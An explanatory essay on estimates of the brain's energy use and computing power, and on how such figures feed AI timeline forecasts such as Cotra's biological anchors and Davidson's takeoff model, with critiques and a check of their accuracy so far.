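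Cannell makes a similar calculation for synapses. He assumes that each synaptic event is equivalent to one analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision. An analogue device represents a number by a quantity of charge, and random variation makes that quantity imprecise unless many charged particles carry it. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events per second, the synapses would need roughly 0.1 to 1 W. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 W.

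Levy and Calvert's finding that neural computation uses 10⁸ times the minimum energy seems to contradict this because they measure computation differently. They compare the energy used with the few bits per second that a neuron computes, while Cannell counts a precise multiplication at every synaptic event and puts the minimum energy for each one at about 500,000 times kT ln 2.

The 8-bit assumption is therefore crucial. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, so 5-bit precision would need only about a sixty-fourth of the energy. Cannell acknowledges that measurements of synapses suggest an average of about 5 bits, but replies that synapses vary in size and that the most precise ones use most of the energy. Padamsey and colleagues' experiment supports the general link between energy and precision, since the mice that used less energy saw less precisely. It does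 not show that synapses need 8 bits, or that they reach a given precision with as little energy as possible.

Readers on LessWrong also challenged the minimum for wires. One pointed out that ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data through 100 metres of copper cable using 2 to 5 W at each end. Counting traffic in both directions, this is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gives as the minimum even with complex error correction. A network cable is far thicker than an axon or the wires on a chip, so his figure may still be realistic for small wires, but it is not a general physical limit. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell answers that some signalling methods waste less energy but need components that are too large or too slow for brains and ordinary chips.

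Cannell's argument about memory is stronger. A computer that simulates a brain-sized network has to read the strength of every connection repeatedly. He calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second, takes 300 kW. That is about 3 picojoules per bit, while the measured figure in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* is about 20. In the brain, each synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connections. Computers can reduce this disadvantage by running many copies of a network at once and using each strength they read for all the copies.

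This supports the idea that the brain is good at avoiding data movement, but it does not show how many FLOP/s the brain's tasks need. A machine could also be much less efficient than the brain and still be useful. In the discussion of the essay, Cannell estimated that a brain-sized system would use about 1 kW per copy if a thousand copies ran together. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one copy would cost about $900 a year, far less than a human worker's wages.

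### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that with present-day chips, a machine far more intelligent than people would need more power than any country can supply. They base their estimate on the Blue Brain Project, which simulates parts of a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million cortical neurons takes 270 kW. Scaled up by neuron count, simulating a human brain would take 2.7 GW, while they put a real brain's power use at 12 W. The simulation also runs about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply the difference in efficiency by 30,000.

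They put the result into what they call the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_ASI is the power that the superintelligence needs, E_brain is 12 W, f is how many times less efficient a computer is than a brain, G is the number of human brains the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set f at 2.7 × 10¹³ and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Surpassing a single person would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing all 8 billion people together would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ W.

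Stiefel and Coggan's value of f contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives 2.25 × 10⁸, but they use 9 × 10⁸. Correcting the error would divide all their results by four, but would not change their conclusion.

A more serious problem is that f measures the computation needed to simulate a brain's biology, which may be far more than the computation needed to do the brain's work. By their figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. That is about 60 times the number of bits that a 20 W brain can erase per second under Landauer's principle. Unless the brain computes nearly reversibly, most of the simulation's arithmetic must go to describing the biology in more detail than the brain's tasks require.

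Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine does not have to copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out shortcuts through clever programming. They consider highly simplified neurons inadequate, but allow that leaving out precise biological detail might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 400 million times lower than the simulation's requirement. The two sides therefore disagree about how much computation the brain's tasks need, which the energy argument was supposed to help determine.

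If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware as efficient as a B200 would need about 450 W to do it, and f would be about 40. Surpassing one person by Stiefel and Coggan's factor of three would take about 1.4 kW. Surpassing all 8 billion people together by that factor would still take 11 TW, roughly nine times the generating capacity of the United States, so energy could limit how many of the 1.4 kW machines run at once. But Stiefel and Coggan define a superintelligence as any man-made system significantly more intelligent than humans, and a machine could meet that definition without surpassing everyone together.

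## How brain-based compute estimates are used in AI forecasts

The simplest kind of forecast starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power and predicts when hardware that fast will be cheap. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted from the long-run fall in computing prices that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ by multiplying his figure for the retina by roughly 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. He expected cheap machines to reach the new figure in the 2020s.

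In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2019.

At 1 Hz, which is closer to what the brain's energy supply allows, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second, 200 times fewer than his own estimate. But if computing power per dollar doubles every year, this difference moves the predicted date by less than eight years, so even a large error about the brain has a fairly small effect on the forecast.

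### From running compute to training compute

A computer as fast as the brain still needs the right software to match human cognition. In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was already faster than the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but nobody could make it think like a person. Kurzweil allowed about ten years for the software and expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. He thought scientists would develop the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, but hardware prices can't be used to predict how long that will take.

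In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the forecast account for the difficulty of finding the software. In machine learning, programmers produce most of the software by training a network instead of writing code. They start with random numbers, called parameters, and adjust them over a huge number of examples until the network performs well. The computation used in this search for a good program is called training compute and can be measured in FLOP.

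She estimates how much compute it would have taken to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer will be able to afford that much. A transformative model is one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The forecast assumes that 2020 methods would work if given enough compute. She puts the chance of this at about 90 per cent, provided "enough" can mean as much computation as all of animal evolution.

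### How large the model has to be

Cotra starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies it by ten, because engineers may not design networks as well as evolution designed brains. The factor of ten comes partly from comparisons between human technologies and their natural counterparts. In a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, the human technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the natural versions and to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make. Cotra compares the compute used to run a model to the energy a technology uses, and the compute used to train the model to the energy needed to manufacture the technology.

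She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. DeepMind's StarCraft player, for example, uses about as much compute when running as a honeybee's brain does. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that she found the two about equally impressive, but questions what that means.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters, because larger networks need more training examples. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra expects a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, which would let it keep up with human speech, reading and reaction times. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.

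### How much training it needs

For her main anchors, Cotra calculates training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the running compute per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α estimated from theory and from how existing networks learn. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

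Cotra's largest source of uncertainty is the horizon, which is how long a model must work before it gets feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model learning to write good novels could need years of subjective time for each example if it can only be judged on whole novels. Cotra expects short horizons to be enough for much useful work, such as customer service and routine coding. But she thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training it might require equally long horizons.

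People can shorten the delay before a model gets feedback by rewarding it immediately for steps that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A long task may also break down into short ones that the model can learn separately. Cotra therefore treats three ranges of delay as separate anchors: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years).

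The medium range has a midpoint of about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours. In a smaller worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values, a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, roughly two per parameter, and the training compute is

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Her published median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is several times lower because she combines probability distributions for the factors instead of multiplying single values. Even this much computation would cost about $300 quadrillion at 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, far more than all the wealth in the world.

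### The other anchors

Three more anchors replace part or all of this calculation. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds, or 32 years, that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives only 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge that a network has to learn.

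She then adjusts the estimate for what companies could already afford. If 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind used for its StarCraft player, were enough for a transformative model, someone would probably have built one. She therefore rules out such low values and gives less weight to those just above them, which raises the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor also uses a running compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but it assumes only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, and horizons of one to 32 years. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible brain. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact network. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guide to how many of the training examples need to be long.

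The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10⁴ FLOP/s. She also assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Uses the human brain's FLOP/s? |
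|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | Yes, multiplied by 32 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | Yes, for running compute and parameters |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Yes, for running compute only |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Yes, for running compute and parameters |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | Yes, for running compute and parameters |
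| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | No |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of these amounts is enough. In that case, Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

### When someone can pay for it

Three trends make a given training run more affordable over time. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022), Cotra assumes that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. She expects spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

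The table below applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor, with algorithms improving twofold every 2.5 years. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. The 2045 spending figure is 1 per cent of US GDP, assuming 3 per cent annual growth from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute (FLOP) |
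|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 times | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 64 times | 10³¹ |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 1,000 times | 5 × 10³⁴ |

On these round numbers, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable in about 2045. Cotra's combined forecast is later because she puts more than a third of the weight on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the chance that no anchor is enough. It gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she posted the report as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

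The median is not very sensitive to moderate changes in these trends and weights. Astral Codex Ten gave the genome anchor no weight and the lifetime anchor more, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2 per cent, and assumed that computing prices would fall more slowly but algorithms would improve faster. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

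### Where brain energy enters

The brain's energy use affects Cotra's forecast mainly through the firing rate in Carlsmith's estimate of brain FLOP/s. Anchors with 80 per cent of the forecast's weight use that estimate. In the three neural network anchors, a model that runs on more FLOP/s also has more parameters and so needs more training examples. If the number of examples rises with the 0.8th power of the number of parameters, training compute rises with the 1.8th power of brain FLOP/s. If the brain needs ten times as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith estimates, training therefore takes about 63 times as much compute in these anchors, and ten times as much in the lifetime and genome anchors.

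On the trends in the table, a factor of 63 delays the medium-horizon anchor only from about 2045 to 2052. If the brain needs a tenth as many FLOP/s, the date is about 2039.

The dispute over firing rates therefore affects the forecast less than its size suggests. Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz and Yu and colleagues' estimate of 1.2 Hz differ by a factor of 7.5. If brain FLOP/s were proportional to the firing rate, this difference would change training compute by a factor of about 38 and the forecast date by four to six years. The real effect is probably smaller, since much of Carlsmith's central estimate could come from computation that does not depend on the firing rate. Horizon length matters far more, because moving from the short to the long range multiplies training compute by about ten million.

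Firing rates also play a minor role in Cotra's parameter count. She expects 0.1 to 10 passes through the network per second, partly because each synapse in the brain receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second. Speech and reaction times support much the same range, so she would not need the energy evidence for this step.

The energy ceiling affects only the upper end of the forecast. It is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting estimates above 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the brain did need 10²¹ FLOP/s, the medium-horizon anchor would rise to about 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is more than 10,000 times the evolution anchor. On Cotra's trends, that much compute would be out of reach this century. Without some ceiling on brain FLOP/s, forecasters would have to take such outcomes more seriously.

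The evolution anchor does not use the human brain's energy or FLOP/s. Cotra bases the nematode's 10⁴ FLOP/s on its roughly 7,500 synapses, or a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. That ratio is similar to Carlsmith's for the human brain, but energy budgets for the human cortex are not evidence for the worm's ratio, especially since most of the worm's neurons signal through gradual voltage changes instead of spikes.

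### The evolution anchor in energy terms

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, tries to estimate the evolution anchor directly from energy. It builds on a suggestion by the AI forecaster Ege Erdil to treat the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. The planet takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for at most about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures under Landauer's principle at 3 K, the temperature of deep space. Erdil lowered this to 10³⁶ FLOP a year because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer, real systems waste energy, a FLOP probably takes hundreds of erasures, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. Over a billion years this comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

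Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer minimum with the efficiency of a person. One version divides the brain's FLOP/s by the brain's power use, and the other divides it by the power the whole body gets from food. They argue that a person must get more computation per joule than the average joule of sunlight yields, because the Earth reflects or the atmosphere absorbs much of that sunlight, so the results should be upper limits. They get 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body's, compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹. Their best guesses are far lower, at 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

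These results do not follow from the method as described. In a billion years the Earth takes in about 4 × 10³³ joules. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the total should be 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. That is about three million times the reported upper limit at the brain's rate, 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which would take only about 300 years of sunlight. Either the calculation includes large deductions for sunlight that never powered a nervous system, or it contains a mistake. If it includes such deductions, the result depends mostly on their size, and its close agreement with Cotra's figure is weak support for it.

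A more direct check is how much energy Cotra's ancestral animals would have needed. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would take 200 GW at the human brain's efficiency. That is slightly more than the 160 GW used by the brains of today's 8 billion people, and about two millionths of the sunlight the Earth takes in. Even if worms were a thousand times less efficient than people, their nervous systems would have needed only about 0.2 per cent of that sunlight. Energy use therefore neither confirms 10⁴¹ FLOP nor gives a strong reason to reject it. Replacing it with 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP would barely change Cotra's forecast, because the change is only a factor of five and the anchor has only 10 per cent of the weight.

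### Davidson's model of the transition

Cotra's model gives a date for one very large training run. In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a description of what happens as AI systems approach that point and begin to speed up AI research themselves. Ahuja and Schmidt list Davidson's model among those that Cotra's report influenced.

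Davidson models how long it takes to go from AI that could perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. As in Cotra's model, each level of ability requires a certain amount of effective compute. He bases his best guess for full automation, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, largely on Cotra's anchors. He guesses that 20 per cent automation takes 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP.

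If effective compute grew only as fast as in the table above, multiplying it by 10,000 would take about ten years, or longer once spending reached its limit. Davidson's median estimate is about three years. In his model, AI that helps design chips and algorithms makes both improve faster, and its economic value attracts more investment, so further automation comes sooner.

In Davidson's forecast, brain FLOP/s mainly affects the 10³⁶ figure, which determines when the transition happens. The length of the transition depends on the gap of 10,000. Davidson also used evidence from brains to estimate that gap, such as how ability varies with brain size among people and between species. An error in the firing rate would shift both ends of the transition by the same factor in compute, so the gap would not change.

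### What forecasters use the brain figure for now

Cotra's report became a standard reference. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey published in 2023 in which it was the second most common source people deferred to on when transformative AI would arrive, after their own "inside view". Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), put the chance of transformative AI by 2055 at about 50 per cent, but in a follow-up he argued that the report's anchors are better for setting bounds on the date than for picking a year. He also used brain FLOP/s to compare AI systems with animals. By this measure, GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse brain, and a model 100 to 1,000 times larger would come within range of a human brain.

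Most forecasters have since moved on to other evidence. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that once AI systems are visibly improving, forecasters can extend the trends they observe and have less need of a starting guess from biology. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by 2026 a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and most forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

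Some recent work still relies on the brain figure. *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, a February 2025 LessWrong post, uses Davidson's model to judge how soon AI might start to accelerate AI research. It therefore relies on a training requirement that came largely from Cotra's anchors.

Davidson and Tom Houlden compare AI training with human lifetime learning in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which considers how far AI could improve through better algorithms alone. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn what an adult knows. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much, and GPT-4 was still worse than people at many jobs. The difference roughly indicates how much more efficient training could become just to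 match human learning. A lower estimate of brain FLOP/s therefore means more room for improvement, whereas in Cotra's model it means that less compute is needed.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes uses the brain to argue that hardware will not be much of an obstacle to human-level AI. In 2023 he estimated that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure and within reach of a single graphics chip. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that a future kind of AI, which learns more as the brain does, will need far less compute than today's language models. Byrnes thinks this kind of AI still requires a new algorithm, and he uses the brain to estimate how little hardware that algorithm would need, not when someone will find it.

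## How the forecasts have fared

Moravec expected cheap machines to perform 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At that price, $1,000 buys the share of an Nvidia B200 chip that performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Moravec was right about the hardware. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 200 times as much computing power by about 2019, and it still does not.

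*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) gives 2040 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, as revised in 1999, and the late 2020s as Kurzweil's. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so both dates look better than Cotra's median of 2052, although she had far more evidence. Kurzweil's date is plausible even though the hardware forecast he based it on failed.

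### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the brain is no guide to when AI will arrive. For example, the brain runs on 20 W, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can first supply a computer with 20 W. Neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors, and these processes are too different for the brain's power use to predict a computer's.

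Yudkowsky thinks comparing computing power is no better than comparing energy use, and only looks more reasonable because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use their operations than about how they use energy. He says the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power developers can afford, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but the other two remain unknown because the brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed with its own methods.

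Yudkowsky did expect the error to go in one direction, because the computing power that AI needs should keep falling as knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less of it. Cotra allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated that at this rate, algorithms would have improved roughly fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with fifty times the computing power. He did not believe this, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

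Yudkowsky's argument from the brain's inefficiency is weaker. He put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum and took this as a sign that its algorithms are also far from optimal. Cannell disputes the figure. Even if it is right, it is poor evidence about algorithms, because an axon uses the same energy to carry a spike whether or not the spike is part of a good algorithm.

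Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, and if systems that used as much power as an insect's brain had abilities like an insect's. He thought computation came close to meeting conditions like these, but power did not.

Karnofsky also denied that the forecast depends on deep learning succeeding. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. By then somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so her date is a soft upper bound. This answers the charge that she ignored new methods, but an upper bound is of limited use to anyone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive. A bound in the 2050s would be correct even if it arrived in 2030.

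Another critic asked what it means for AI to need 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP "with 2020 methods" if those methods stop improving long before that point. One defender answered that every algorithm stalls eventually, but researchers keep finding new ones, so performance keeps rising with computing power. This answer assumes that the pattern will continue. It has so far. Astral Codex Ten reviewed the forecast in February 2026 and found that the relation between compute and performance had mostly held. Yudkowsky had suspected that the exact GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Today's models have gone well past that point, although developers have also added new kinds of training.

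### The growth rate that was wrong

In a narrower criticism quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist said that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He added in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

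Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower, because researchers cannot optimise for it directly as they can for a benchmark. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two to three years, which is an improvement of about 1.3 times a year.

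Later data from Epoch AI put the rate at about threefold a year. The table compares the growth Cotra and Davidson expected with the actual growth between 2020 and 2025, as Astral Codex Ten reports. The expected growth in physical compute is the total growth divided by the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
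| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, the difference in effective compute is a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they did not account for developers using longer training runs.

Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, she would have forecast that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.7 a year and effective compute by a factor of 4.7, still less than half the observed rate. Astral Codex Ten also attributes the error to the choice of task, because measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Researchers had already found most of the savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while work at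 the frontier left much more room for improvement.

The rate at which models become cheaper to develop is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says they become three times cheaper each year, but the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers a rate of 60 times a year for matching abilities that earlier models already had. A reader of the post pointed out that newer models may score well because developers tuned them to the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Either would make progress look faster than it was.

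Cotra's model used a range of values for the compute that AI needs but single numbers for the rates of progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought this made the forecast overconfident. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040.

### What moved Davidson's model to 2030

The comparison of growth rates comes from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*. According to Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's growth rates moves the model's forecast for human-level AI to 2030. But Crox attributes only about half of that change to the faster growth rates, and the rest to a much lower estimate of how much compute AI needs.

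| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Compute requirement cut from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over faster and slower scenarios | About 2030 |

Crox's growth rates also differ a little from those in the table above. Crox's rate for effective compute is about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the original settings of Davidson's interactive model.

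The lower requirement is extrapolated from recent AI models, not from the brain. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to 2022 algorithms, and guessed that they could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5 per cent leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than the figure Davidson had taken largely from Cotra's anchors.

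The version of the model that gives a date of 2030 no longer uses the brain's FLOP/s and instead extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. Brains still play a small part through Davidson's estimate of the millionfold gap. The new starting point is also uncertain, as Crox considers anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible for the AI models of 2024 and calls the figure hard to ground in data.

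### Disagreement over the lesson

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled the result. A reply on LessWrong disagrees, arguing that averaging several estimates reduces random error only if each has some connection to the answer. Cotra's evolution anchor consists almost entirely of the computation done by tiny worms, which has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. The reply treats this as a sign that the procedure for choosing anchors went wrong, and so distrusts the other anchors too.

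Astral Codex Ten had already answered part of this by pointing out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that dropping all of them except a brain-sized network with a medium horizon barely changes the forecast. So the worms did not cause the error in the date, though the remaining anchor could still be wrong.

The reply also disputes the claim that AI has not had the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected. Since 2024, developers have made models much better by letting them compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Some of the recent progress therefore came from a source Cotra did not model. A commenter answered that this source runs out fairly quickly, because a model that computes for long enough costs more than hiring a person. Astral Codex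 Ten describes the change as too small to explain much of an error of so many orders of magnitude.

Other readers suspected that Cotra would have ended up near 2050 whatever the evidence on algorithms, because a much earlier date would have sounded absurd in 2020. Nobody can test this directly, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls changing the values in her spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate. Using the same anchors, he got a median of about 2030, roughly twenty years earlier than hers.

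The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found a different problem, which *Open Thread 422* publicized. Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this gap on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a V100 chip's FLOP per watt with the brain's. Hardly any of these comparisons depend on how good machine learning was in 2020, so, as Schneider-Joseph points out, they would have given about the same gap twenty years earlier or later.

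The forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If Cotra had made the same comparisons in 2015, she would have arrived at the same requirement but counted progress from five years earlier. At 3 times a year, five years of progress reduce the requirement by a factor of about 240, which is more than most disputes about firing rates could change it. The comparison with the V100 is also flawed because calculating the brain's FLOP per watt requires an estimate of its FLOP/s.

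### How far the brain estimate moves the date

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then a forecaster who is wrong about the training requirement by a factor m is wrong about the date by

log m / log g years.

If training compute is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s, as in Cotra's lifetime and genome anchors, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s moves the forecast date by 1.8 years at the growth rate she and Davidson expected, and by one year at the observed rate. The shift is 1.8 times as long in her neural network anchors, where larger models also need more data.

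| Error in brain FLOP/s | In proportion, 3.6 times a year | In proportion, 10.7 times a year | With more data, 3.6 times a year | With more data, 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 times (0.16 or 1.2 Hz) | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 1.0 year | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times (10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) | 7.2 years | 3.9 years | 13 years | 7.0 years |

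The first row shows the most that the dispute over firing rates could move the date.

An error in the growth rate has a much larger effect. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so effective compute has to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude. That takes about 21 years if it grows 3.6 times a year and 11 years if it grows 10.7 times a year. The mistake about growth therefore shifts the forecast by about ten years. At the faster rate, an error in brain FLOP/s would have to be nearly a millionfold to shift it as much, even if the training data needed rises with brain FLOP/s.

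These shifts are short only while growth stays fast. Crox expects physical compute to keep growing at its present pace until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If physical compute then stopped growing and algorithms still improved 3 times a year, a tenfold error in brain FLOP/s would shift the forecast by 2.1 years, or 3.8 with the extra data. The brain's firing rate therefore matters more to a forecaster who expects AI to take until the 2040s than to one who expects it by 2030.

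### Where AI stands in late 2026

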